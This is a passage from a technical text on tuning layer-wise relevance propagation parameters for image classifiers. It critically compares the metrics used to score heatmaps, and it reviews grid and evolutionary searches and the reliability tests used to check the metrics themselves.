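The tests in the last three sections score LRP settings, so a user can compute heatmaps under many settings and keep the setting that scores best. Bermúdez Schettino compared LRP rules quantitatively in his 2022 thesis, and other researchers have automated the search and tried thousands of settings. Such a search is fairly easy to run, but it is harder to know what a high score means.

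### The steps of a search

1. Put the layers into groups that share a parameter value.
2. Choose candidate values for each group.
3. Choose the measure to optimize, called the objective.
4. Score the candidates on one set of images and pick the best.
5. Score the pick and an untuned preset on images that played no part in the search.

Grouping layers keeps the search small. With six values of gamma, four groups give only 1,296 settings. The effect of gamma usually levels off as gamma increases, so it makes sense to put most candidates below 1 and add a few large ones. If the best candidate is the largest or smallest, the range was probably too narrow. For epsilon, the user should choose fractions of the typical total input in each layer, as the TU Berlin tutorial does.

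A metric is useful as a search objective only if its scores change with the parameter settings. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, first released in 2022, Frederik Pahde and colleagues computed the faithfulness correlation for photographs from PASCAL VOC. Replacing pixels affected their networks' outputs so little that the scores were close to zero. Even with larger perturbations, every method scored between 0.03 and 0.05 on VGG-16 and 0.0 on a large EfficientNet. A search using this objective would mostly be responding to noise.

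The three-input network from the section on LRP rules shows how much depends on the objective. The table scores the six gamma values that Pahde and colleagues later used in their own search. The last column is the distance the heatmap moves when $x_1$ drops from 0.76 to 0.74, the small change that switches $h_1$ off. Lower is better in every column:

| Gamma | Entropy | Infidelity, one input at a time | Flipping to 0 | Jump in the heatmap |
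|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 3.00 | 8.0 | 4.27 |
| 0.1 | **0.55** | 1.78 | 8.0 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | **1.50** | 6.5 or 8.0 (tie) | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.67 | **6.5** | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.04 | **6.5** | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.86 | 8.5 | **0.04** |

Selecting by entropy gives 0.1, by infidelity 0.25, by pixel flipping 0.5 or 1, and by stability 10, all with the same network, input and candidate values.

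### A grid search on VGG-13

Pahde and colleagues found much the same in a real classifier. They divided the layers of a VGG-13 with batch normalization into four groups: convolutional layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the fully connected layers. (The caption to their example heatmaps gives different boundaries and includes a thirteenth convolutional layer, which VGG-13 does not have.) They tried every combination of the six gamma values for the four groups, with and without canonization, or 2,592 settings in all.

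They scored each setting on five properties: faithfulness, measured by region perturbation with blurred replacements; localization, by mass and rank accuracy; complexity, by the Gini index; robustness, by average sensitivity; and randomization, by the random logit test. The best combination of gammas was different for faithfulness, localization and complexity, so the example heatmaps for the best settings differ visibly.

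The importance of each layer depended on the property being measured. Robustness depended mainly on gamma in the lowest convolutional layers, and gamma elsewhere had no effect on it. The random logit score depended mostly on gamma in the fully connected layers. This fits the example with fur, snout and ears, in which alpha = 1 just below the output made the "dog" and "cat" heatmaps more alike. For faithfulness, the best gamma in the lowest layers changed considerably when the researchers canonized the network.

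A high gamma in the lowest layers scored well on faithfulness, localization and complexity alike, apparently because it removed noise. The 2019 overview chapter had recommended LRP-gamma for these layers on the grounds that people find the result easier to understand. The grid search suggests that, at least in VGG-13, using it there does not reduce faithfulness as measured by region perturbation.

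Most of these findings come from averages. To show the effect of gamma in one group, the researchers held it fixed and averaged over the 216 combinations of the other three. That is a reasonable way to see which layers matter, but it can hide a good combination. Suppose a network has two groups, two gamma values and these (invented) faithfulness scores, where higher is better:

| | Upper gamma = 0 | Upper gamma = 1 | Average |
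|---|---|---|---|
| Lower gamma = 0 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower gamma = 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.25 | |

Choosing the value with the better average in each group gives a lower gamma of 1 and an upper gamma of 0. That combination scores 0.35, while another setting scores 0.50. The user therefore has to compare the scores of individual settings.

Pahde and colleagues wanted to show that the choice of parameters matters, and their experiment shows this convincingly. They did not test the best-scoring settings on separate images or recommend particular gamma values. A user with another network can use the same method but has to repeat the search.

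### Presets before and after canonization

The same researchers compared fixed rules on four networks, using 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with up to 640 images each. The table shows how canonization changed the scores of two Zennit presets, EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1. In the last two columns, lower is better:

| Network | Preset | Faithfulness | Gini index | Mass accuracy | Average sensitivity | Class similarity |
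|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | EpsilonPlus | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| VGG-16 | Alpha2Beta1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | EpsilonPlus | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 | Alpha2Beta1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
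| EfficientNet-B0 | EpsilonPlus | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Alpha2Beta1 | **0.29 → 0.20** | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | EpsilonPlus | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| DenseNet-121 | Alpha2Beta1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.44 |

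Canonization usually made the heatmaps sparser and better at locating objects, and it seldom lowered faithfulness. The exception is EfficientNet-B0 with alpha = 2, where faithfulness fell from 0.29 to 0.20. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this preset suits EfficientNets poorly. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because faithfulness also fell on PASCAL VOC, from 0.18 to 0.11 for EfficientNet-B0 and from 0.12 to 0.08 for the larger EfficientNet-B4.

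Canonization also changes which preset scores best. On the original EfficientNet-B0, alpha = 2 scores slightly higher than EpsilonPlus (0.29 to 0.28), but on the canonized network it scores much lower (0.20 to 0.30). A user who tuned the rules before canonizing the network could end up with the worst combination in the comparison, so the user should decide whether to canonize before the search or as part of it.

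Optimizing for sparseness can favor less faithful heatmaps, as the DenseNet rows show. Without canonization, many of the heatmaps concentrate on small groups of pixels and score slightly better on the Gini index than the canonized ones. But region perturbation shows that these pixels do not reflect what the network uses. The contrast between sparseness and faithfulness was greatest for Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to LRP with alpha = 1 in every layer. Canonization lowered its Gini index from 0.66 to 0.62, so a search for the sparsest heatmap would have rejected canonization even though it raised faithfulness from 0.15 to 0.31.

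The random logit test measures class similarity. The researchers say that similarity tends to rise with canonization because localization improves, and heatmaps that concentrate on the object look more alike whichever class they explain. The tendency is weak in these eight rows, where similarity rises four times and falls three times. One of the falls is for EfficientNet-B0 with alpha = 2, where faithfulness got much worse. That change would have looked like an improvement on the random logit score alone.

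Pahde and colleagues also ran the random logit test on a network for CLEVR-XAI. They used alpha = 1 in every layer above the input and the $z^B$-rule at the input, the combination that Arras and colleagues had found best at locating objects. Heatmaps for an answer and for a random other answer to the same question were practically the same, with a similarity between 0.98 and 1.0. Arras and colleagues had observed that the heatmaps in this benchmark change with the question, but judging by these scores, they hardly depend on the answer. Choosing the rule by how well its heatmaps overlap with the right object would therefore have led to one that cannot show why the network answered "red" instead of "blue".

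### An evolutionary search on VGG-16

A grid restricts each group to a few values. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) instead searched a continuous range and gave each layer of VGG-16 its own value. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the scores and no gradients. It draws 100 candidate settings at random around a current best guess, scores them, and moves the guess towards the better ones. It also adjusts how it draws the next candidates. For example, if high values in one layer work best with low values in another, it starts to draw such pairs more often. With a limit of 300 rounds, a run can test up to 30,000 settings.

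The researchers applied one rule, either LRP-alpha-beta or LRP-epsilon, to every layer. They tuned its parameters on 64 ImageNet images to optimize faithfulness correlation, sparseness or average sensitivity, and reported all three measures on the ImageNet validation set. LIME, one of the methods they compared it with, covers parts of an image at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

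| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Tuned LRP-epsilon | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Tuned LRP-alpha-beta | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned LRP-alpha-beta beats the other methods on all measures, but LIME has a higher average faithfulness in their results. They point out that LIME's scores vary widely. The numbers also have more serious problems.

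They define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but they report 1.46 and 2.24, and values of 1.44 in the appendix, without explanation. They must have computed something other than the formula they print. It may have been a covariance, which has no upper limit and grows with the size of the relevance scores. In that case, a search could raise "faithfulness" simply by choosing a large alpha, because LRP-alpha-beta produces larger positive and negative scores as alpha rises. It is unclear whether this happened, and readers cannot interpret the reported values without a correct definition.

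The printed formula for sparseness has a different fault. It divides the sum of the absolute relevance scores by the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{\sum_i |R_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}$$

This equals 1 when a single pixel has all the relevance and $\sqrt{d}$ when *d* pixels share it equally, so it grows as relevance spreads out. In the small network it is 1.32 for gamma = 0 and 1.60 for gamma = 1, and the heatmap for gamma = 0 is the more concentrated one. Zhang and colleagues say that their measure lies between 0 and 1 and that higher values mean a more concise explanation, but neither is true of this formula. Their reported values lie between 0 and 1, so the code probably used another measure. The work they cite for sparseness uses the Gini index, which would fit their description. They also give a range of 0 to 1 for average sensitivity but report 1.16 for LRP-0.

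The faithfulness score of tuned LRP-epsilon is odd for another reason. The search allowed any epsilon above 0 and up to 1, and a tiny epsilon makes the rule almost identical to LRP-0. A search for faithfulness should have scored close to LRP-0's 0.086 or higher, but the tuned rule scored only 0.058. The search may have missed better values, the score may come from a setting tuned for another measure, or the two LRP implementations may differ. Whatever the cause, this row is not evidence that tuning made the explanations more faithful.

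Most users want to know whether 30,000 trials beat a preset that needs none. Even with correct measures, the comparison could not show this, because it includes no standard composite, such as EpsilonPlus. Optimized composites did not consistently beat a single rule, which the researchers attributed to the size of the search and the computation it required. If the search covered all assignments of rules to layers, it included the single-rule settings, so the best composite can't score lower than the best single rule. The result would then reflect the difficulty of the search and provide little evidence about composites.

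The example heatmaps also don't show whether tuned LRP-alpha-beta can distinguish classes, which the rule is known to do poorly when used in every layer. Before displaying the heatmap for a class, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all classes. Suppose two classes have the heatmaps (10, 5.0) and (10, 5.2). They are nearly identical, but subtracting their average leaves (0, −0.1) and (0, 0.1), which a colour scale fitted to each picture would show as complete opposites. Running the random logit test on the original heatmaps would have been more informative.

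### Why a good gamma for one network can fail on another

Values from a published search may not transfer to another model. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) call gamma = 10 too low for SwinV2-Tiny, a vision transformer, and gamma = 1,000 appropriate. That is 20,000 times the 0.05 that Achtibat and colleagues chose for linear layers outside attention in their vision transformers. The grid on VGG-13 ended at 10, the value called too low for SwinV2-Tiny.

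The evidence consists of an example heatmap for a photograph of a tricycle and removal curves for SwinV2-Tiny, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-S, with the most relevant regions removed first. Faithfulness, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, got much worse when Binder and colleagues set gamma too low or beta too high.

The formula for LRP-gamma suggests why. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive contributions to a neuron and $N$ the size of the negative ones. The rule divides by $(1+\gamma)P - N$. If $N$ is larger than $P$, some value of gamma makes this denominator zero, and values near it make the relevance explode. The table shows a neuron with $P = 1$ and $N = 11$ that passes down a relevance of 1:

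| Gamma | Denominator | Relevance sent to the positive inputs | Relevance sent to the negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 9 | −1 | −10 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 11 | 1 | 12 | −11 |
| 100 | 90 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

Here gamma = 10 is the worst possible choice, and a moderate increase from 0 makes the heatmap noisier instead of cleaner. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Binder and colleagues prove limits on the size of the relevance scores for any gamma above 1 that satisfies

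$$\gamma^{-1/2}\, N < P, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma > \left(\frac{N}{P}\right)^2$$

for every neuron with at least one positive contribution. The neuron in the table needs a gamma above 121. Binder and colleagues say that the required gamma depends on the scale of the activations. More exactly, it depends on the balance between negative and positive contributions, since doubling all the activations leaves the ratio unchanged.

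In a network with ReLUs and no biases, an active neuron always has more positive than negative input, so the denominator cannot vanish and gammas below 1 are safe from this problem. A neuron with $P = 1$ and $N = 11$ would be inactive and have no relevance to pass on. In transformers, neurons with negative total input can receive relevance, because the activation function is usually smoother and lets some negative values through, and many linear layers have no activation function directly after them.

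This probably explains at least part of the gap between 0.05 and 1,000, but Binder and colleagues did not check whether their condition held in the preprint's experiments. Implementations may also use different formulas. When a neuron's total is negative, a developer can enlarge the negative contributions instead of the positive ones. This keeps the denominator away from zero, and a much smaller gamma may then work. Anyone who copies a gamma should therefore copy the exact formula too.

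Binder and colleagues also use a variant with automatic tuning, which they call lifted gamma. For the tricycle heatmap they set it to 10, the same number that they consider too low for ordinary gamma, so the two scales are not interchangeable. Their main experiments compare how quickly different heatmaps settle when a user averages them over altered copies of an image. For each photograph, they averaged the heatmaps for two separate sets of 25 recoloured copies and measured the distance between the two averages. The table divides the median distance for gradient heatmaps by the median distance for LRP, after scaling all averages to the same size. A number above 1 means that the LRP averages agreed better than the gradient averages:

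| Network | Gamma = 1,000 | Lifted gamma = 1,000 | Alpha = 1, beta = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| SwinV2-Tiny | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

In the three-input network, ordinary LRP-gamma was already close to the alpha = 1 rule at gamma = 10. In these networks, it still behaves very differently from that rule at gamma = 1,000, and its averages are less stable than those of the gradient. Lifted gamma comes much closer to the alpha = 1 rule and matches it on ResNet-50.

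The better stability helps anyone who averages heatmaps, but it doesn't show that lifted gamma is more faithful. Since lifted gamma behaves so much like alpha = 1 here, a user should also run the random logit test on it before comparing classes.

Relative LRP, a variant from 2025, aims to avoid such parameters. That would make explanations easier to reproduce, since there would be no value to search for or copy wrongly. Relative LRP would still need the same tests against an outside measure as other rules, because rules without parameters can disagree. LRP-0 and the flat rule, for example, have no parameters and give very different heatmaps.

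### Overfitting to the images and to the metric

A search can overfit by picking a setting that happens to suit the images in the search, or one that exploits a weakness of the metric. Testing the setting on new images reveals the first kind of overfitting but not the second.

Even if all the candidates are equally good, their measured scores will differ by chance, and the highest will overstate the true quality. With 30,000 independent candidates, chance alone would put the highest score about four standard errors above the average. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.11 across images for the faithfulness of tuned LRP-alpha-beta. With 64 images, the standard error is about 0.014, so chance could raise the highest score by about 0.06. The effect is smaller when similar settings are scored on the same images, because their errors are largely the same.

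An error of 0.06 is much smaller than the gap between 1.46 and 0.086, so overfitting to the 64 images cannot explain that result. But it would be much larger than the difference between two good presets. On the original VGG-16, for example, EpsilonPlus and the preset with alpha = 2 scored 0.36 and 0.38 on region perturbation. To tell such presets apart, the user needs many more images and a separate set for the final comparison.

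Testing on separate images does not help if the metric gives misleading explanations good scores. In the small network, entropy was lowest near gamma = 0.125 because two effects of $x_2$ cancelled, which made the input seem irrelevant. If the same cancellation occurs in many images, the same gamma will also score best on the test images, and the user will report an improvement that comes from hiding an input.

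In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang and colleagues found that optimizing for sparseness turned the heatmaps into outlines of the objects, sometimes without the interior. Optimizing for faithfulness or low sensitivity produced heatmaps that covered broad areas. They suggest that the outlines may show the network recognising objects by their contours, which they compare with the early stages of human vision. But the network was the same in all three searches and only the objective changed, so the thin outlines probably result from the sparseness objective, which rewards concentrated relevance.

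The researchers also optimized two measures at once. They looked for settings that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, and chose a balanced one among them. The chosen settings scored almost as well on each measure as the settings tuned for that measure alone, such as 1.44 for faithfulness together with 0.672 for sparseness. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means heatmaps that look quite different can get nearly the same faithfulness score, so the score does not determine which heatmap to trust.

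The usual way to report a search makes the problem worse, because it compares LRP, tuned for a metric, with untuned methods on that same metric. This favors LRP, since the other methods could be tuned too. LIME, for instance, has settings such as the size of the image segments it covers. The same caution applies to the gain that Achtibat and colleagues measured for LRP-gamma on vision transformers.

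A better report includes at least one measure that the search did not use and that differs in kind from the objective. After a search with blurred replacements, a removal test with grey squares is a weak check, because networks can respond to both kinds of damage in similar ways. The random logit test or a set of images with known answers is more likely to expose a setting that merely exploits the objective. If the tuned setting scores better than the preset on the objective but worse on the other measure, the report should show both results. If the user then changes the setting to improve the second score, that measure becomes an objective too, and the user needs a new measure for the check.

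Pahde and colleagues propose instead choosing LRP settings whose heatmaps imitate those of a slower method such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The user would run SHAP on a sample of images, find the gammas that match it best, and then explain all other images at the speed of LRP. The user could easily check the match by comparing the two methods on new images. But the tuned LRP would also inherit SHAP's assumptions, including its choice of what replaces a missing feature, so this approach suits users who already trust SHAP for their problem and only want it to be faster.

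## Deciding when measures disagree about the best setting

In both the three-input network and VGG-13, the gamma that a search finds depends on the measure being optimized. To find out why, Maeß and colleagues looked at how a value of gamma affects the heatmaps of all the classes together, rather than scoring one heatmap at a time.

### Stability and class sensitivity

They begin with a table called the redistribution matrix, which has one row for each input feature and one column for each class. Each column is the heatmap for its class, divided by the heatmap's sum so that the column adds up to 1. Multiplying the matrix by the class scores recovers the heatmaps. In the earlier example with fur, snout and ears, multiplying by 5 for "dog" and −3 for "cat" gives 0, 6 and −4, the same values as for the difference between the two scores.

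A matrix stretches some vectors and shrinks others, and its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, $\sigma_1$, is the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. If it is large, a small change in the scores can cause a large change in the heatmap, which shows up as noise. If all the other singular values are zero, every class has the same heatmap up to a constant, which is the collapse that Sixt and colleagues found with alpha = 1. Maeß and colleagues therefore define

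$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{combined score} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}{\sigma_1}$$

Sensitivity here means sensitivity to the class, and higher is better for all three. For the "dog" and "cat" scores, the values are:

| Gamma | "Dog" column (fur, snout, ears) | "Cat" column | Singular values | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined score |
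|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.60, −0.40 | 1.33, −1.00, 0.67 | 1.80, 1.07 | 0.56 | **2.09** | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.71, 0.53, −0.24 | 1.00, −0.50, 0.50 | 1.28, 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.53 | **1.20** |
| Infinity | 0.57, 0.43, 0 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.96, 0.39 | **1.05** | 1.03 | 1.08 |

Raising gamma makes the heatmaps more stable but less sensitive to the class, and the combined score is highest at intermediate values of gamma, a region Maeß and colleagues call the sweet spot.

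For stability, they also derive a formula that contains gamma directly. Let *c* be the size of a neuron's negative input divided by its positive input, taken for the neuron in the layer where this ratio is highest. If every neuron that passes on relevance has more positive than negative input, one LRP-gamma step can increase the total absolute relevance by at most a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

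In the three-input network, $h_1$ receives 4 and −3, so *c* is 0.75. The factor is 7 for gamma = 0 and 2.2 for gamma = 1. Each factor equals the sum of the absolute values of the shares that $h_1$ passes down per unit of relevance, which are 4 and −3 for gamma = 0 and 1.6 and −0.6 for gamma = 1.

The factors multiply from layer to layer. For ten layers with *c* = 0.75, the limit on growth is about 282 million for gamma = 0, about 2,700 for gamma = 1 and about 4 for gamma = 10. This helps explain why a small gamma already removes much of the noise in a deep network. The real growth is usually far below the limit. In the three-input network, LRP-0 turns 3.5 units of relevance into 5.5 units of absolute relevance, which is growth by a factor of 1.57, while the formula's limit is 7. The formula also always gives a lower limit for a higher gamma and doesn't account for class sensitivity, so it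 cannot be used to find the best value.

### The best gamma by each measure

Maeß and colleagues compared the combined score with pixel flipping and entropy on VGG-16 and a small handwritten-digit classifier, using 100 images for each network. In VGG-16, they varied gamma only in the first three blocks of convolutional layers and used the $z^B$-rule at the input. For pixel flipping, they replaced the top 5% of features with values based on the surrounding pixels.

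| Measure | Best gamma, VGG-16 on ImageNet | Best gamma, digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel flipping | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The three measures partly agree, since intermediate values are best on all of them. But on VGG-16 the best values differ by a factor of 7.5. Maeß and colleagues also use gamma = 0.3 as their example of a setting that is stable but not very sensitive to the class.

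Pixel flipping can miss this fault because it records the score of only one class. In the example with fur, snout and ears, removing the fur lowered the "dog" score most, so a heatmap that ranks the fur first does well in the test, although fur supports "cat" just as much. Ranking the fur first is right if the user wants to know what produced the "dog" score, but not very helpful if the user wants to know why the network chose "dog" over "cat". The two values of gamma may both be reasonable, for different questions.

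### Whether the combined score settles the matter

The combined score needs neither a replacement value nor unnatural images, and it checks for two faults that researchers had mostly tested separately. Computing it takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for an ImageNet photograph, which is still practical for a sample of images.

However, the score doesn't measure whether the heatmap matches how the network responds when the input changes. Suppose a program puts all the relevance for each of the 1,000 classes on that class's own pixel, whatever the photograph shows. All the singular values are then 1. The combined score is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6, which is the highest possible, while the best LRP setting on VGG-16 scored 1.24.

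The result also depends on which classes the user includes. Suppose the network has a third class to which fur, snout and ears contribute 4, −2 and −1.9, for a score of 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives a column of 40, −20 and −19, which outweighs the other two. The combined score becomes 1.00 for gamma = 0, 1.05 for gamma = 0.5 and 1.06 for infinite gamma. Infinite gamma now scores best, although the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" are the same as before. A classifier with 1,000 classes can easily have some scores near zero.

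The best setting also depends on how the two factors are combined. Multiplying stability by sensitivity makes gamma = 0.5 the best of the three settings in the table, while adding them makes gamma = 0 the best, with a sum of 2.65 against 2.31 and 2.08.

The combined score also ranks methods differently from pixel flipping. On ImageNet, LRP's best combined score of 1.24 is below those of Integrated Gradients (1.26) and SmoothGrad (1.31), but in the flipping test LRP ties with SmoothGrad and beats Integrated Gradients. Maeß and colleagues conclude that the measures disagree about the best parameter values, and they advise caution in drawing general conclusions from any one measure. Their analysis is a good account of the trade-offs in setting gamma, but using the combined score to choose gamma needs as much justification as using any other measure.

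### Testing the measures themselves

If measures disagree, some of them may be unreliable. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a set of tests to check this. They test only reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results), because testing validity (whether it captures the intended property) would require correct explanations to compare with.

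MetaQuantus makes two kinds of change to the input or to the network's weights. Minor changes, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, leave the predicted class the same, while disruptive changes, such as adding noise of up to 1, alter it. A reliable measure should give much the same scores and rankings after a minor change and clearly worse scores after a disruptive one. Hedström and colleagues score how well a measure meets each requirement from 0 to 1 and average the results.

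They tested ten measures on ImageNet by scoring three explanation methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, and an approximation of Shapley values. The ranges in the table cover changes to the input and changes to the weights:

| Measure | Same rank after a minor change | Worse score after a disruptive change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 | **0.70** |
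| Faithfulness correlation | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.48 |
| Gini index | 0.86–0.87 | 0.40–0.65 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.75–0.77 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.58 |
| Pointing game | 0.90–0.94 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.54 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.92–0.94 | 0.02–0.45 | 0.61 |

The result for faithfulness correlation is the most useful one here. After changes too small to affect the prediction, its ranking of three methods kept a method in the same place no more than a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. That is a strong reason not to tune LRP with this measure, at least in this form, because two values of gamma usually differ less than these three methods do.

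The column on disruptive changes is harder to interpret because it relies on the assumption that an explanation gets worse when the network or the image does. But LRP may describe a damaged network well, and its heatmap may be just as simple as before. In that case, entropy should not change. Binder and colleagues raised a similar objection to ranking explanation methods by their response to random weights.

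A measure can also pass these tests without measuring explanations. For example, a measure could ignore the heatmap and return the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted. All methods would get the same score, so their ranks would never change, and the score would drop when a disruptive change altered the prediction. This measure should get an overall score of at least 0.75, more than any of the ten real measures. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that they can test only reliability. MetaQuantus can therefore justify rejecting a measure, but a high score is not a reason to trust the measure.

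### Unreliable measures and different properties

Two measures can disagree because at least one is unreliable or because they measure different things. Tomsett and colleagues examined this in 2020 with reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. According to a summary by Gevaert and colleagues, the scores depended heavily on details such as whether removed pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Measures that were all supposed to capture accuracy did not seem to capture the same property.

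Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 measures, more explanation methods and eight datasets, and reached the same conclusion. The measures disagree partly because the two removal orders test opposite ends of a ranking, and a heatmap can be good at one end and poor at the other.

They also found that results for the same measure varied a lot between datasets, including results for the test with random weights. They recommend computing the measures anew for each use instead of relying on published rankings. For LRP, this is one more reason not to copy a gamma that did well on ImageNet to a network for medical scans.

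Noise can weaken the correlation between two measures even when they capture the same property. If each measure correlates only 0.5 with a repetition of itself, the two cannot be expected to correlate more than 0.5 with each other, even then. To check whether noise explains a disagreement, a user can repeat each measure on new images or with new random replacements. If each measure ranks the settings consistently across repetitions but the two rankings still differ, the disagreement is not just noise.

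Recent benchmarks contain examples of both kinds of disagreement. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, compares how its measures rank explanation methods. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with other faithfulness measures, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two other faithfulness measures did not correlate with the rest and also could not statistically distinguish the methods, which suggests noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), by contrast, argues that rankings from deletion and insertion tests depend strongly on the replacement value. Testing on more images would not remove this disagreement, because each replacement value defines a different test.

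The number of measures keeps growing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 in 362 sources, many of them minor variants of one another. A user who computes dozens of them can find support for almost any setting.

### The circularity of validating a measure

To validate a measure, researchers would have to check that it gives good scores to correct explanations, but they would need a valid measure to know which explanations are correct. Hedström and colleagues add that even images designed to have a known correct explanation do not fully solve this problem, since the network may not process them in the intended way.

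One option is to test measures and methods on small cases with known answers. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with unit tests, which programmers use to check that a piece of code gives the expected result in a simple case. It notes that without known answers, most measures show only how methods compare with each other, not whether any of them is good. Unit tests can expose clear errors, such as relevance assigned to an input that the network ignores.

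They work less well for choosing gamma. Every weight in the three-input network is visible, yet measures still disagree about its best gamma. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output when $x_1$ is present and lowers it when $x_1$ is absent. We can't tell from this whether the relevance of $x_2$ should be positive or negative without first deciding what relevance should mean.

Shanklin and colleagues build their reply on this point. They argue that "faithful" has a common meaning, which is that the explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, but that this meaning leaves several choices open. They write a range of faithfulness measures as combinations of three parts:

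1. the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the tester observes the model;
2. the assessment, meaning what counts as a favourable response to each comparison;
3. the aggregation, meaning how the tester turns the assessments into one number.

In pixel flipping, the altered images are the comparisons, a large drop in the score is a favourable response, and the average is the aggregation. Replacing pixels with a blur instead of black changes the comparisons. Switching to infidelity also changes the assessment, because an overestimated drop then counts against the heatmap. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which measure is valid in general, because there is no single property that they should all measure. A tester has to justify each of the three choices by what the explanation is for.

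This avoids the circular reasoning, but the measure can still be too noisy to use after the tester has made the three choices, so the reliability tests still apply.

### One measure, several measures or a measure for each use

Some researchers still look for a single score. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) sets out four requirements that a reliable explanation should satisfy together. One is that features carrying the same information, such as height in inches and in centimetres, should receive consistent relevance. The paper argues that the field lacks a single measure that combines such properties, and that ad hoc tests leave users with explanations that are reliable in one setting but not in another.

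Combining the measures into one score requires deciding how much class sensitivity to trade for stability, and the formula obscures that decision. In the "dog" and "cat" example, replacing a product with a sum was enough to change the best gamma. Wanting one score is still understandable, since a user has to pick one setting and a search algorithm needs either a single objective or a rule for balancing several.

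On the second view, quality has several dimensions, and users should see them side by side. Sarpong and Commey write that faithfulness, stability and agreement with human annotations are different quantities, and that a method can do well on one and fail another. They advise evaluating a method with several diverse measures and reporting the disagreements. This is more honest than an aggregate, but it often leaves many settings to choose from. Of the six values of gamma scored on four measures in the previous section's three-input network, only gamma = 0 can be ruled out, because gamma = 0.1 is at least as good on every measure. Compared with any other value, each of the remaining five is better on at least one measure.

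Shanklin and colleagues defend the third view, that the use of an explanation determines which measures matter. Their example comes from US consumer credit, where a lender who rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. A bank has proposed a procedure that chooses a fixed number of reasons by their average contribution to the model's decision. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

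Even a detailed legal requirement does not settle everything. A company could also abuse the process by describing the use in whatever way favours the explanation it wants to give. According to work cited by Shanklin and colleagues, the ambiguity of such explanations lets providers select ones that are hard to contest. Stating the use before computing any scores reduces this risk, and so does letting someone other than the provider choose the measures.

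The second and third views fit together well, because researchers can use the measures to describe the trade-offs and then choose between them based on the explanation's intended use. Advocates of a single score are most convincing when they limit it to one use, for which they can defend the weights.

### A case from climate science

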